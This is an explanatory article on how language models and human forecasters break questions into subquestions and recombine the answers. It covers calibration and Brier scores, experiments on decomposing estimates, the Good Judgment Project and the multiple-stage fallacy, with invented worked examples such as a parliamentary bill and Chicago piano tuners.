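# Self-generated subquestions and calibrated judgment in language models

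## What a subquestion, a recombination and a calibrated judgment are

A large language model is a program that has learned from text to predict what comes next. People use such models to answer questions and to estimate the probabilities of future events. Before answering a question, a model can write and answer smaller questions, called subquestions. Decomposition means replacing a question with a set of subquestions, and recombination means turning their answers into a final answer. A direct judgment is an answer to the whole question without explicit subquestions. Researchers on human forecasting studied decomposition and recombination in people long before anyone tried them on language models.

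Suppose that on 1 October a forecaster is asked whether the Clean Rivers Bill, now before the lower house of a two-chamber parliament, will become law by 31 December. The bill is invented, but questions of this type are common. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions, including one on whether Britain's Sentencing Bill would receive Royal Assent by 31 December 2025.

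### Five ways to split a question

**Conjunctive chain.** The Clean Rivers Bill becomes law only if the lower house passes it, the upper house agrees to it and the president signs it in time. A conjunctive chain lists conditions like these and multiplies their probabilities, each one conditional on those before it (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(law) = P(lower house) × P(upper house | lower house) × P(signature in time | both houses) = 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50

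The 0.70 is the chance that the bill passes the upper house given that it has passed the lower house, and passing the lower house is evidence of political support. The online writer niplav (2024) notes that the product is right only if the listed events are necessary and sufficient for the outcome. If the government could also add the text of the bill to the budget act, the product would omit that route and be too low.

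The forecaster can also split a question into **exclusive scenarios** and add their probabilities. For example, the upper house may pass the bill without amendments, or it may amend the bill and send it back for the lower house to accept. If the forecaster gives 0.35 to enactment in time without amendments and 0.15 to enactment in time with them, the total is again 0.50. The scenarios must not overlap, because the sum would count the overlap twice, and together they must cover every way the answer could be yes. niplav also describes a recursive version, in which the forecaster can split any part again by either method, forming a tree.

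**Conditioning on a related event.** An event can matter to the bill without being a step towards it. Say the governing coalition faces a confidence vote in November. The forecaster puts 0.80 on its survival, 0.60 on the bill becoming law if it survives, and 0.10 if it falls:

P(law) = 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.50

This is the law of total probability, which Potash (2026) used to test language models in *Latent Coherence*. The same method works for unknown amounts. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) describes estimating the mean amount under each event and weighting those means by the events' probabilities.

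**Product of quantities.** Some questions call for a numerical estimate. To judge whether the upper house will have time to debate a bill before its winter recess, a forecaster can estimate the length of the debate and compare it with the hours left in the calendar. If members table 180 amendments, half reach the floor and each of those takes ten minutes, the debate needs 900 minutes, or 15 hours. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, studied estimates of this type, such as the number of pairs of men's trousers made in the United States in a year. They used "decomposition" only for multiplication and noted that people usually call an additive split "segmentation". Other authors use "decomposition" for both.

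The answer to an **informative subquestion** should change the forecast, but the wording of the main question doesn't determine by how much. Two examples are "Will the opposition leaders allow their members a free vote?" and "How many bills introduced in September became law by the new year under past governments?" Bosse and colleagues had an agent write questions like these. They told it to avoid questions with near-certain answers and to make the subquestions different from one another, so that the forecaster would learn something from each.

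Two groups have tried to define what makes such a subquestion informative. In its conditional-tree experiments, the Forecasting Research Institute asked skilled forecasters for their probability of a distant outcome under each possible answer to a nearer question, then used these probabilities to work out how much information the nearer question would provide. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, count a subquestion as a crux if repeated runs of a model disagree on it and a different answer might have changed the conclusion. In their example, the main question is whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. The weight to give a rival airline's recent bankruptcy is a crux if the runs differ on it, but Frontier's cash position is not a crux if every run agrees on it, even though it sounds decisive.

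### Recombination by formula or by judgment

Unlike a chain, a set of scenarios, a conditioning event or a product of quantities, informative subquestions don't come with a rule for combining their answers, but Bayes' rule can provide one. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that uses Bayes' rule this way. The system starts from a base probability and converts it to odds, the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. It then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each further piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the answer is yes than if it is no.

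For the bill, suppose 40% of comparable bills pass by the end of the year, which gives odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. The government has reserved a debating day in November, which the forecaster thinks is three times as likely for a bill that will pass as for one that will not. The opposition has threatened to delay, which is half as likely for a bill that will pass as for one that will not. The new odds are 0.67 × 3 × 0.5 = 1, or a probability of 0.50. This multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. If the opposition made its threat because of the debating day, the two ratios partly reflect the same development, and the forecaster should not multiply them without adjustment. Cao and colleagues have their agent merge, revise or discard factors that share a cause.

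Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, leave even less to the model. Their model reads one piece of evidence at a time and reports what it implies for each possible outcome, but never writes a forecast. Ordinary code does the Bayesian update. They compare this with "Monolithic Prediction", where the model reads all the evidence together and writes a probability. Cao and colleagues' term narrative aggregation refers to a similar practice, in which an agent weighs its evidence in prose and then attaches a number.

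Instead of using a formula, a model can combine the sub-answers by making a further judgment. Bosse and colleagues gave the final forecaster the sub-forecasts and the research behind them, told it to use them if they helped, and warned it not to anchor on them too much. This lets the model discount a sub-answer that looks doubtful, but it can also neglect a sound one, and a reader may not be able to tell from the final number. A formula uses every sub-answer, including the bad ones, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

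Formulas can also be used to check a model's probabilities against each other. If a model gives the bill 0.65 when asked directly, but its probabilities for the parts multiply to 0.50, the numbers break the rules of probability and at least one of them must be wrong. A set of probabilities that obeys those rules is coherent, but it can still be badly wrong about what parliament will do.

### One context or several

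*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of using subquestions to answer a question. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes a subquestion, answers it, writes the next one and continues to the final answer, all in a single stretch of text. A model's context is the text it can see when it produces an answer. In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context that doesn't include the main question.

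In factored decomposition, the model has to keep track of its subquestions, because one may depend on the answer to another. For the bill, it might list "Who chairs the environment committee?" and "How did that person vote on the last water bill?" It can answer only the first in a fresh context, because the second doesn't identify the person. Once it has the name, it puts it into the second question and sends that to a new context. It keeps updating its list until it signals that it has enough answers. It then sees the main question with all the subquestions and their answers, and replies.

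The choice of context is independent of the choice of recombination, and existing methods fill all four combinations.

| | Sub-answers in one context | Sub-answers in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula** | niplav: the model lists conditions, estimates each and multiplies, all in one reply | Chen and colleagues: one call for each piece of evidence, then a Bayesian update in code |
| **Model's judgment** | Radhakrishnan and colleagues: chain-of-thought decomposition | Radhakrishnan and colleagues: factored decomposition; Bosse and colleagues: sub-forecasters who do not know the main question |

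### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Evaluating probabilities requires many forecasts, because one outcome provides little evidence about a probability. If the Clean Rivers Bill fails, for example, that does not make a forecast of 0.50 right or wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the example that about 80% of the events with a forecast near 0.80 should occur. Discrimination, which some authors call resolution or refinement, is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

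The Brier score covers both. For N forecasts p, with outcomes y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, it is the mean squared gap:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always reports 0.50 scores 0.25. The score is strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.70 and reports it expects 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 1.00 instead raises the expected score to 0.30.

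To separate the two qualities, put forecasts with the same probability into groups. Let n be the number of forecasts in a group, f the forecast, o the share of events in the group that happened, and ō the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ n(f − o)² − (1/N) × Σ n(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term, calibration, measures miscalibration, so zero is best. The second term, discrimination, is subtracted from the first, so higher is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts them.

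Anna and Ben forecast whether each of ten bills will become law, and five do. Anna gives each bill a probability of 0.50. Ben gives 0.95 to five bills, four of which pass, and 0.05 to the other five, one of which passes.

| Forecaster | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: 0.50 on every bill | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben: 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
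| Ben with his numbers moved to 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone predict which bills will pass. Ben is overconfident, since events he rates at 95% happen 80% of the time, but he knows something and his score is better. His overconfidence is also easy to correct, because someone who has his record can shift his numbers towards 50%. Adjusting Anna's numbers wouldn't help, because she gave every bill the same one. Overconfidence can still hurt a score more than knowledge helps it. If only three of Ben's five favourites had passed, and two of the five he expected to fail, his score would have been 0.3625, much worse than Anna's.

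A calibration figure alone can therefore mislead. Resin (2026) re-examined a method for correcting the probabilities of seven image classifiers in *Calibration in Context*. On one set of pictures, with scores multiplied by 100, the method cut the average miscalibration term from 0.063 to 0.009. But it also blurred distinctions that the classifiers had drawn correctly, so the Brier score rose from 0.78 to 1.83 and the share of wrong labels rose from about 5% to 11%.

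The formula is exact when forecasts take a few distinct values, as Anna's and Ben's do. When nearly every forecast is different, the analyst has to sort them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the calibration of 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven bins, and the plots differed drastically. To avoid this, they determine the bins from the data, assuming that a higher forecast should never go with a lower frequency of rain.

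The discrimination term also measures how much an answer to a subquestion improves a forecast. Before the confidence vote, the forecaster's 0.50 on the Clean Rivers Bill has an expected Brier score of 0.25. After the vote, the forecast moves to 0.60 or 0.10, and learning the result lowers the expected score by 0.04, to an average of 0.21 over the two outcomes. A model that poses this subquestion in October can only answer it with a probability, 0.80, so its overall forecast is the weighted sum of 0.60 and 0.10, which is still 0.50. Until the vote takes place, splitting the question helps only if it leads the model to better probability estimates or to evidence it would otherwise have missed.

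### Reading off a model's confidence

When a model writes "0.50" for the bill, that forecast is its stated confidence. For a factual subquestion, such as who chairs the committee, confidence means the probability that the model's answer is correct. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the ways of measuring confidence into verbalized confidence, token probabilities and consistency across responses.

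Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes on request. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model internally assigns to each possible next token, the small unit in which it produces text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) takes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that a long name does not count as less certain merely because it is long. Consistency is the share of replies that agree when a researcher asks the model the same question several times. If eight of ten replies name the same chair, the confidence is 0.80.

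Some measures combine a model's stated confidence with other information. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one measure takes the most common answer among several replies and assigns it the average confidence stated in the replies that gave it. Another computes the expected value of the digit after the decimal point in the model's stated confidence, using the probabilities of the ten digits the model could write there.

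These measures can give different results for the same answer, and each depends on how the researcher takes it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training on human feedback can worsen the calibration of token probabilities, and that stated confidence shifts with the wording of the prompt. Kim and Kang held the answers of five models fixed and changed only the text placed before each answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one (0.5 is chance), also rose from 0.568 to 0.757. AUROC measures discrimination and is usually reported with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins.

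Agreement between replies needs particular caution in forecasting, because it shows that the model's estimate is stable, not how likely the event is. A model that gives the bill a 0.50 chance of passing in ten replies out of ten agrees with itself completely but is still as unsure as a forecaster can be.

### Four views of decomposition

Research on human judgment suggests that people estimate a hard quantity better when they break it into parts they know more about. Critics reply that this distorts the overall estimate, especially for long chains of conditions that must all hold, where the product of their probabilities tends to be too low. In least-to-most prompting, a model lists subproblems from easy to hard and solves them in that order, on the assumption that each answer makes the next problem easier. Factored cognition splits a large piece of thinking into many small tasks with little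 context each. It assumes that sub-answers are more trustworthy when the model produces them without seeing the whole question.

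## The case for breaking an estimate into parts

Decision analysts, who help people make hard choices by putting numbers on probabilities and values, have long recommended decomposition. In a 1968 textbook, Howard Raiffa summed up the method as "divide and conquer", which means splitting a complex problem into simpler ones, thinking those through, and joining the results by logic. *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) gives several reasons why this should improve estimates. A person who works through the parts takes more factors into account than one who answers at once, and errors in the parts tend to offset each other. A computer can also combine the parts better than most people can in their heads.

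The argument assumes that people know more about the parts than about the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea what its yearly circulation would be, but they would reject both 1,000 and 100 million. They know more than they first think, and easier questions may help them use the rest of what they know.

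The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls the method Fermi-ization, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. He and Dan Gardner recommend it in *Superforecasting*, their book on the most accurate forecasters in Tetlock's research. The book advises forecasters to separate the knowable parts of a problem from the unknowable ones and so "flush ignorance into the open", according to Farnam Street's summary, *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the research, reduces the method to three steps in *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox*: breaking the question into subquestions, estimating each independently, and recombining the estimates.

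Careful splitting also makes it harder to answer the wrong question. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes one of Tetlock's examples, the question of whether tests on the body of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium. A forecaster may slip into judging whether Israel would have been willing to assassinate him. The real question also depends on whether a laboratory could still detect the poison and whether someone else could have used it.

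### Fermi's piano tuners

Fermi liked to ask how many piano tuners there are in Chicago. Hardly anyone knows, but most people can make a reasonable guess at four quantities that determine the number. The figures here are illustrative:

- Chicago has about 2.7 million people.
- There is one piano for every 50 people, including pianos in schools, churches and bars. That makes 54,000 pianos.
- Owners have each piano tuned once a year, which makes 54,000 tunings.
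- A tuner does three tunings a day on 250 days a year, or 750 in all.

Number of tuners = 2,700,000 × 1/50 × 1 ÷ 750 = 72

Anyone can look up the population, and the number of working days in a year is common knowledge, but the number of pianos is much less certain. If there is only one for every 100 people, the answer drops to 36. Unlike a direct guess of "about 100", the breakdown lets someone who wants a better estimate see what to research, and someone who disagrees can point to the figure they dispute.

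### How errors combine in a product

Guesses at large quantities tend to be off by a multiple, so their errors are convenient to measure in powers of ten. The size of the log10 error is 1.0 for an estimate that is ten times too high or too low, and about 0.3 for one that is off by a factor of two. When a person multiplies several estimates, their log errors add, with overestimates counted as positive and underestimates as negative.

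Suppose a direct guess at the number of piano tuners has a typical error of 1.0, while each of the four factors has a typical error of 0.3. "Typical error" here means the standard deviation of the log error, with no general tendency to guess high or low. For n factors with the same typical error s, and the same correlation ρ between the errors of any two,

typical error of the product = s × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

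If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is 0.3 × √4 = 0.6. The decomposed estimate is then typically wrong by a factor of four, compared with a factor of ten for the direct guess. Correlation between the errors removes much of this advantage.

| Method | Correlation between errors | Typical log10 error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct guess | – | 1.0 | 10 |
| Four factors | 0 | 0.6 | 4 |
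| Four factors | 0.5 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Four factors | 1 | 1.2 | 16 |

The direct guess is better when the correlation between errors is above about 0.59. Errors can easily be correlated when one person makes all the estimates. Someone who imagines Chicago as an unusually musical city may overestimate both the number of pianos and how often people tune them. MacGregor and Armstrong note that if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Overestimating how many pianos a tuner can service would help offset these errors, because the calculation divides by that number.

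Even independent errors cancel only partly, so the product of the four factors has twice the typical error of any one of them. The method works here only because people know each factor much better than they know the number of tuners. If they could guess that number to within a factor of three, a log error of about 0.5, breaking it into the four factors would make the estimate worse. Adding more factors also reduces the advantage, and with eleven independent factors the typical error is back to 1.0.

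This matches the conditions that MacGregor and Armstrong set for decomposition. The target should be hard to estimate, the parts should have smaller relative errors than the target, and the parts' errors should not have a strong positive correlation.

### Random error in a stated probability

Probabilities need a slightly different analysis, which Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer provided in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988). They borrowed a model from psychological measurement, in which a stated probability is an underlying judgment plus a random error. For example, a person who gives a bill a 0.60 chance of passing on Monday may give it 0.70 on Friday without learning anything new. The researchers worked out how much random error a decomposed probability has, given the properties of its parts, and compared it with the error of a direct judgment.

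The simplest case is conditioning on one related event, such as the government surviving its confidence vote in the Clean Rivers example. Call the probability of the event q, and the bill's chances with and without it a and b, so that the combined probability is qa + (1 − q)b. If the three random errors are independent, then apart from a very small term

variance of the result = q² × var(a) + (1 − q)² × var(b) + (a − b)² × var(q)

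Variance is the square of the typical error. The first two terms show why conditioning can reduce noise. The result is a weighted average of two judgments, so their random errors partly cancel. The last term is the variance added by estimating q as well. The table assumes a typical random error of 0.10 in each of the three probabilities and in a direct judgment.

| Related event | q | a | b | Typical random error of the result |
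|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even chance, with little effect on the bill | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.073 |
| The confidence vote | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| An even chance, with a large effect on the bill | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.107 |

Conditioning on the confidence vote hardly helps, because the government will probably survive and so most of the weight falls on one judgment. In the last row, conditioning makes the forecast noisier, since any error in q has a large effect. This is a problem because forecasters would naturally ask about the events with the largest effect. Such an event can still be worth using if it makes the other judgments easier. If thinking about the vote separately cuts the errors in a and b to 0.05, the forecast's error falls to about 0.065.

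A forecaster who uses more conditioning events has more judgments to average, but each added event changes the task. Earlier analyses assumed that the precision of the judgments and the informativeness of the events stay constant however many events there are. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) argues that this assumption is unreasonable and, for some of the quantities, mathematically impossible. Its models allow for cases where decomposition always helps, never helps, or helps only near the best number of events.

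Averaging also does not reduce a bias that the judgments share. If an admirer of the government puts both a and b 0.10 too high, the combined probability is also 0.10 too high. Kleinmuntz therefore planned experiments to estimate random and systematic error separately, according to the University of Illinois' *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*.

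Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher tested the method on graduate business students in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). In two experiments, they compared the probabilities students gave directly for 32 general knowledge questions with probabilities calculated from the students' conditional judgments. They repeated the questionnaire to see how much the answers changed, and measured accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, the family that includes the Brier score. The calculated probabilities were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones.

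Kleinmuntz and colleagues give two explanations, that random errors average out and that conditioning makes probabilities less extreme. Suppose a student, asked directly, puts 0.95 on an answer being right. The student then considers a related fact and puts 0.70 on it being true. They put 0.97 on the answer if the fact is true and 0.70 if it is false, which gives a combined probability of 0.89. Less extreme probabilities help people who are overconfident, just as Ben's score improved when his forecasts moved towards 0.50, but they would hurt someone whose extreme probabilities were justified.

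The experiments are good evidence that decomposition can improve estimates of probabilities as well as quantities. They are weaker evidence about forecasting. A related fact may help a student recall a half-remembered answer to a general knowledge question, but there is no answer to recall when the question is about a future event, such as whether a bill will pass in December.

### Experiments on estimating quantities

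Most of the evidence for decomposition comes from estimates of quantities that people could have looked up. Armstrong and colleagues gave 151 students at the Wharton School either a set of direct questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, or the same questions broken into parts. For the tobacco question, students with the decomposed version estimated the population, the share of people who smoked cigarettes, how many they smoked a day, and so on. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer has an error ratio of 1 and an answer that is ten times too high or too low has a ratio of 10.

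Students given the decomposed questions did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed estimates. Decomposition helped more when the students knew less about the subject. In a group that competed for cash prizes, the median error ratio for the number of American families was 1.3 with either method. For the number of postcards that Philadelphia schoolchildren sent in for a chewing-gum contest, the median error ratio was 831 with direct questions and 148 with decomposed ones.

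The researchers wrote the parts themselves, choosing ones that people had fairly good general information about. They also ran a small test in which 11 students wrote their own parts for two problems and another 11 received ready-made parts. The students who wrote their own did worse on both problems, though the differences were not statistically significant. The main results therefore show that people can benefit from well-chosen subquestions, but not whether people can choose good subquestions themselves.

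MacGregor and Armstrong later reanalysed these data along with a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. They suspected that decomposition helps mainly with very large numbers that people are unsure about. A misprint in an early article had put the number of postcards at 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later authors repeated it. In the 1988 study, decomposition cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 on six problems whose answers had more than seven digits and whose estimates varied widely. It raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 on five problems, such as the number of physicians, where the answers were smaller and the estimates closer together.

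They then ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in a university newspaper. The participants received either direct or decomposed versions of ten problems. The table gives the geometric means of the error ratios.

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
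| Athletic shoes made in a year, in pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made in a year, in pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production in a year, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
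| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |

Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six large quantities and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they get this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold on the large quantities, while the error on the small ones grew by a median factor of about 1.5. The gains for shoes and trousers could be due to chance.

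Decomposition failed for Argentine immigrants because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the total, so they had several hard questions to answer instead of one. The researchers had expected people to know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the median estimate was wrong by a factor of almost two. Decomposition did help with wheat production, a large and unfamiliar number whose parts were easier to estimate. Uncertainty about the total is not enough for decomposition to help. Direct guesses about bank failures were wrong by a factor of ten, and decomposition made them worse.

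MacGregor and Armstrong recommend testing a problem on about 20 people before decomposing it. If people are unsure of the answer and the highest quarter of the guesses average seven digits or more, the analyst should consider splitting the problem, then check whether the recombined estimates agree more closely than the direct ones. If they don't, the direct estimates are the better choice. MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge that the seven-digit threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the number of digits depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco has four digits in miles and nine in inches.

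The participants also gave the probability that each estimate was within 10% of the truth. They expected 38.9% of their answers to direct questions to be that close, but 10.9% were. For decomposed questions, they expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. Their overconfidence fell from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points only because they became less confident, since slightly fewer of their answers were within the 10% range. This fits Tetlock's claim that listing the parts exposes ignorance, but MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work itself may lower people's confidence.

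Reviews of this research have been cautious. In *Research on Forecasting*, which covers work from 1960 to 1984, Armstrong thought the advice to decompose was reasonable but had little evidence behind it. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends the method for highly uncertain quantities, especially those in the millions or in unfamiliar units, and warns that correlated errors are especially harmful when the parts are multiplied.

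A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, found few studies that had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group's. Most of these studies concerned time series. In one, people extended a series more accurately when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately. In another, they did better when they judged the effect of each special event on a series separately. The review also cites a warning by Goodwin and Wright that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or if there are so many that people get tired. The forum post notes that none of this research tests forecasting a yes-or-no event by multiplying probabilities, a method that critics say makes forecasts too low.

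Another reason to expect smaller gains for forecasts of this type is that decomposition helped most where direct guesses were wrong by a factor of 30 or more. If the true chance of an event is between 10% and 90%, a forecaster who says 50% is wrong by a factor of five at most. Errors as large as those in the car-accident problem are possible only when the probability is very small. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at one in 100 million.

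### What the Good Judgment Project shows

Advocates of Fermi-ization often cite the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 the project competed against other university teams in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The project's volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

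The project won by a wide margin. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that its average Brier scores over more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of the official control group, the competing teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. But the winning forecasts combined several methods. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits training, teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, the selection of the best forecasters into elite teams, and the algorithms that combined individual forecasts. The overall margin is therefore weak evidence for how much any one of them helped.

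The effect of training is clearer, because the project assigned it to forecasters at random. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that a course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over the control group, and that the benefit appeared in all four years of the tournament. Some of the benefit may have come from extra effort, since Kokotajlo notes that trained forecasters made more predictions per question, but the training seems to have had a direct effect too.

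Decomposition was at most a small part of that course. In the first year, one version taught forecasters to use base rates and statistical models, average different views and watch for common biases. Another version, called scenario training, came closer to Fermi-ization. It taught people to make the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up correctly, question their assumptions, identify the main causes and consider the best and worst cases. The project later merged the two versions and revised the result using lessons from its best forecasters.

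No published analysis separates the effect of decomposition from that of the rest of the course. Chang and colleagues call for research on which parts of the training worked. The nearest evidence comes from trained forecasters who reported which of the course's principles they had used in a forecast. Kokotajlo writes that only the use of comparison classes, which means asking how often similar events have happened before, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. A forecaster can ask that as one of several subquestions, but can also ask it alone, without breaking the estimate into parts. And since the forecasters chose which principles to apply, the correlation may partly reflect the kinds of question where a good comparison class was easy to find.

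*Superforecasting* claims more than these data show. Farnam Street describes the book's recommendations as themes "experimentally demonstrated to boost accuracy", but the experiment tested the course as a whole, and the book's advice is not identical to the course. Kokotajlo finds it hard to tell how much of Tetlock's description of the best forecasters comes from data and how much from interviews with them. Skilled forecasters split questions up, which is a good reason to test the practice, but they may be accurate for other reasons.

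IARPA also limited the tournament to near-future events that its question writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers expect the benefits of training and selection to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether these methods produce teams that can handle extreme risks. The tournament therefore cannot show whether decomposition helps with very small probabilities, where direct guesses can be wrong by the largest factors.

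## The case that parts distort the whole

Critics of decomposition also worry about very small probabilities, because anyone can produce one by multiplying a few ordinary-looking numbers. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, editor of FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump won the following summer. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Silver's explanation that the 2% results from giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages as an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

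### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, made this forecast his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy. He says people commit it when they list the stages an outcome has to pass through, give each a probability, multiply, and trust the small result. He argues that this result tends to be too small because people do not properly condition each stage on the ones before it, overlook other routes to the outcome, and avoid probabilities close to one, so every added stage lowers the result. Someone who already doubts the outcome will also be tempted to list more stages.

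Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in August 2015, even though Trump won. He objects to what the chain behind the 2% figure implied seven months later. By then Trump had passed four of the six stages, and two more at 50% each would leave a 25% chance of the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%.

Political Wire (2016) quotes Silver as saying that Trump's odds on the betting exchange Betfair fell from about 70% in late March to 56% on 1 April. Even 56% is more than twice what the chain implied.

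The final probability is very sensitive to the probabilities of the stages, as this table shows for chains whose stages all have the same conditional probability.

| Probability of each stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 12 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Multiplying six stages at a probability of 0.9 each gives 0.53, while six at 0.8 give 0.26. Few people can tell an 80% chance from a 90% chance by introspection, yet using 80% instead of 90% for every stage halves the forecast. The whole chain has even odds if each stage has a probability of about 0.89.

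Yudkowsky thinks that readers who have learned about overconfidence are especially prone to this. To match the market in March 2016, a forecaster had to give Trump something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Without a market price to support them, both figures would have sounded rash. A forecaster who lowers them to be modest ends up with too low a probability for the nomination, and is therefore overconfident that it won't happen.

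### Conditioning on a surprise

A simple example shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose Trump's appeal to voters is either strong or weak, and in August nobody knows which. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and the chance that he is strong is one in three. His chance of passing any stage, considered by itself, is then 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.50, the figure Silver used. But each stage he passes is evidence that he is strong, which raises his chance of passing the next one.

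| Stage | Chance that he is strong, given that he got this far | Chance of passing, given that he got this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives 0.18, eleven times the 0.016 that comes from using 0.50 for every stage. After four stages, the chance of passing the remaining two is 0.79, which is close to the market's figure, although the inputs here are invented.

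Silver knew the probabilities had to be conditional and described them as chances of surviving each subsequent stage. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. In August, Silver was probably picturing Trump as he knew him then, competing for delegates in the spring, instead of a Trump who had already beaten most of the field.

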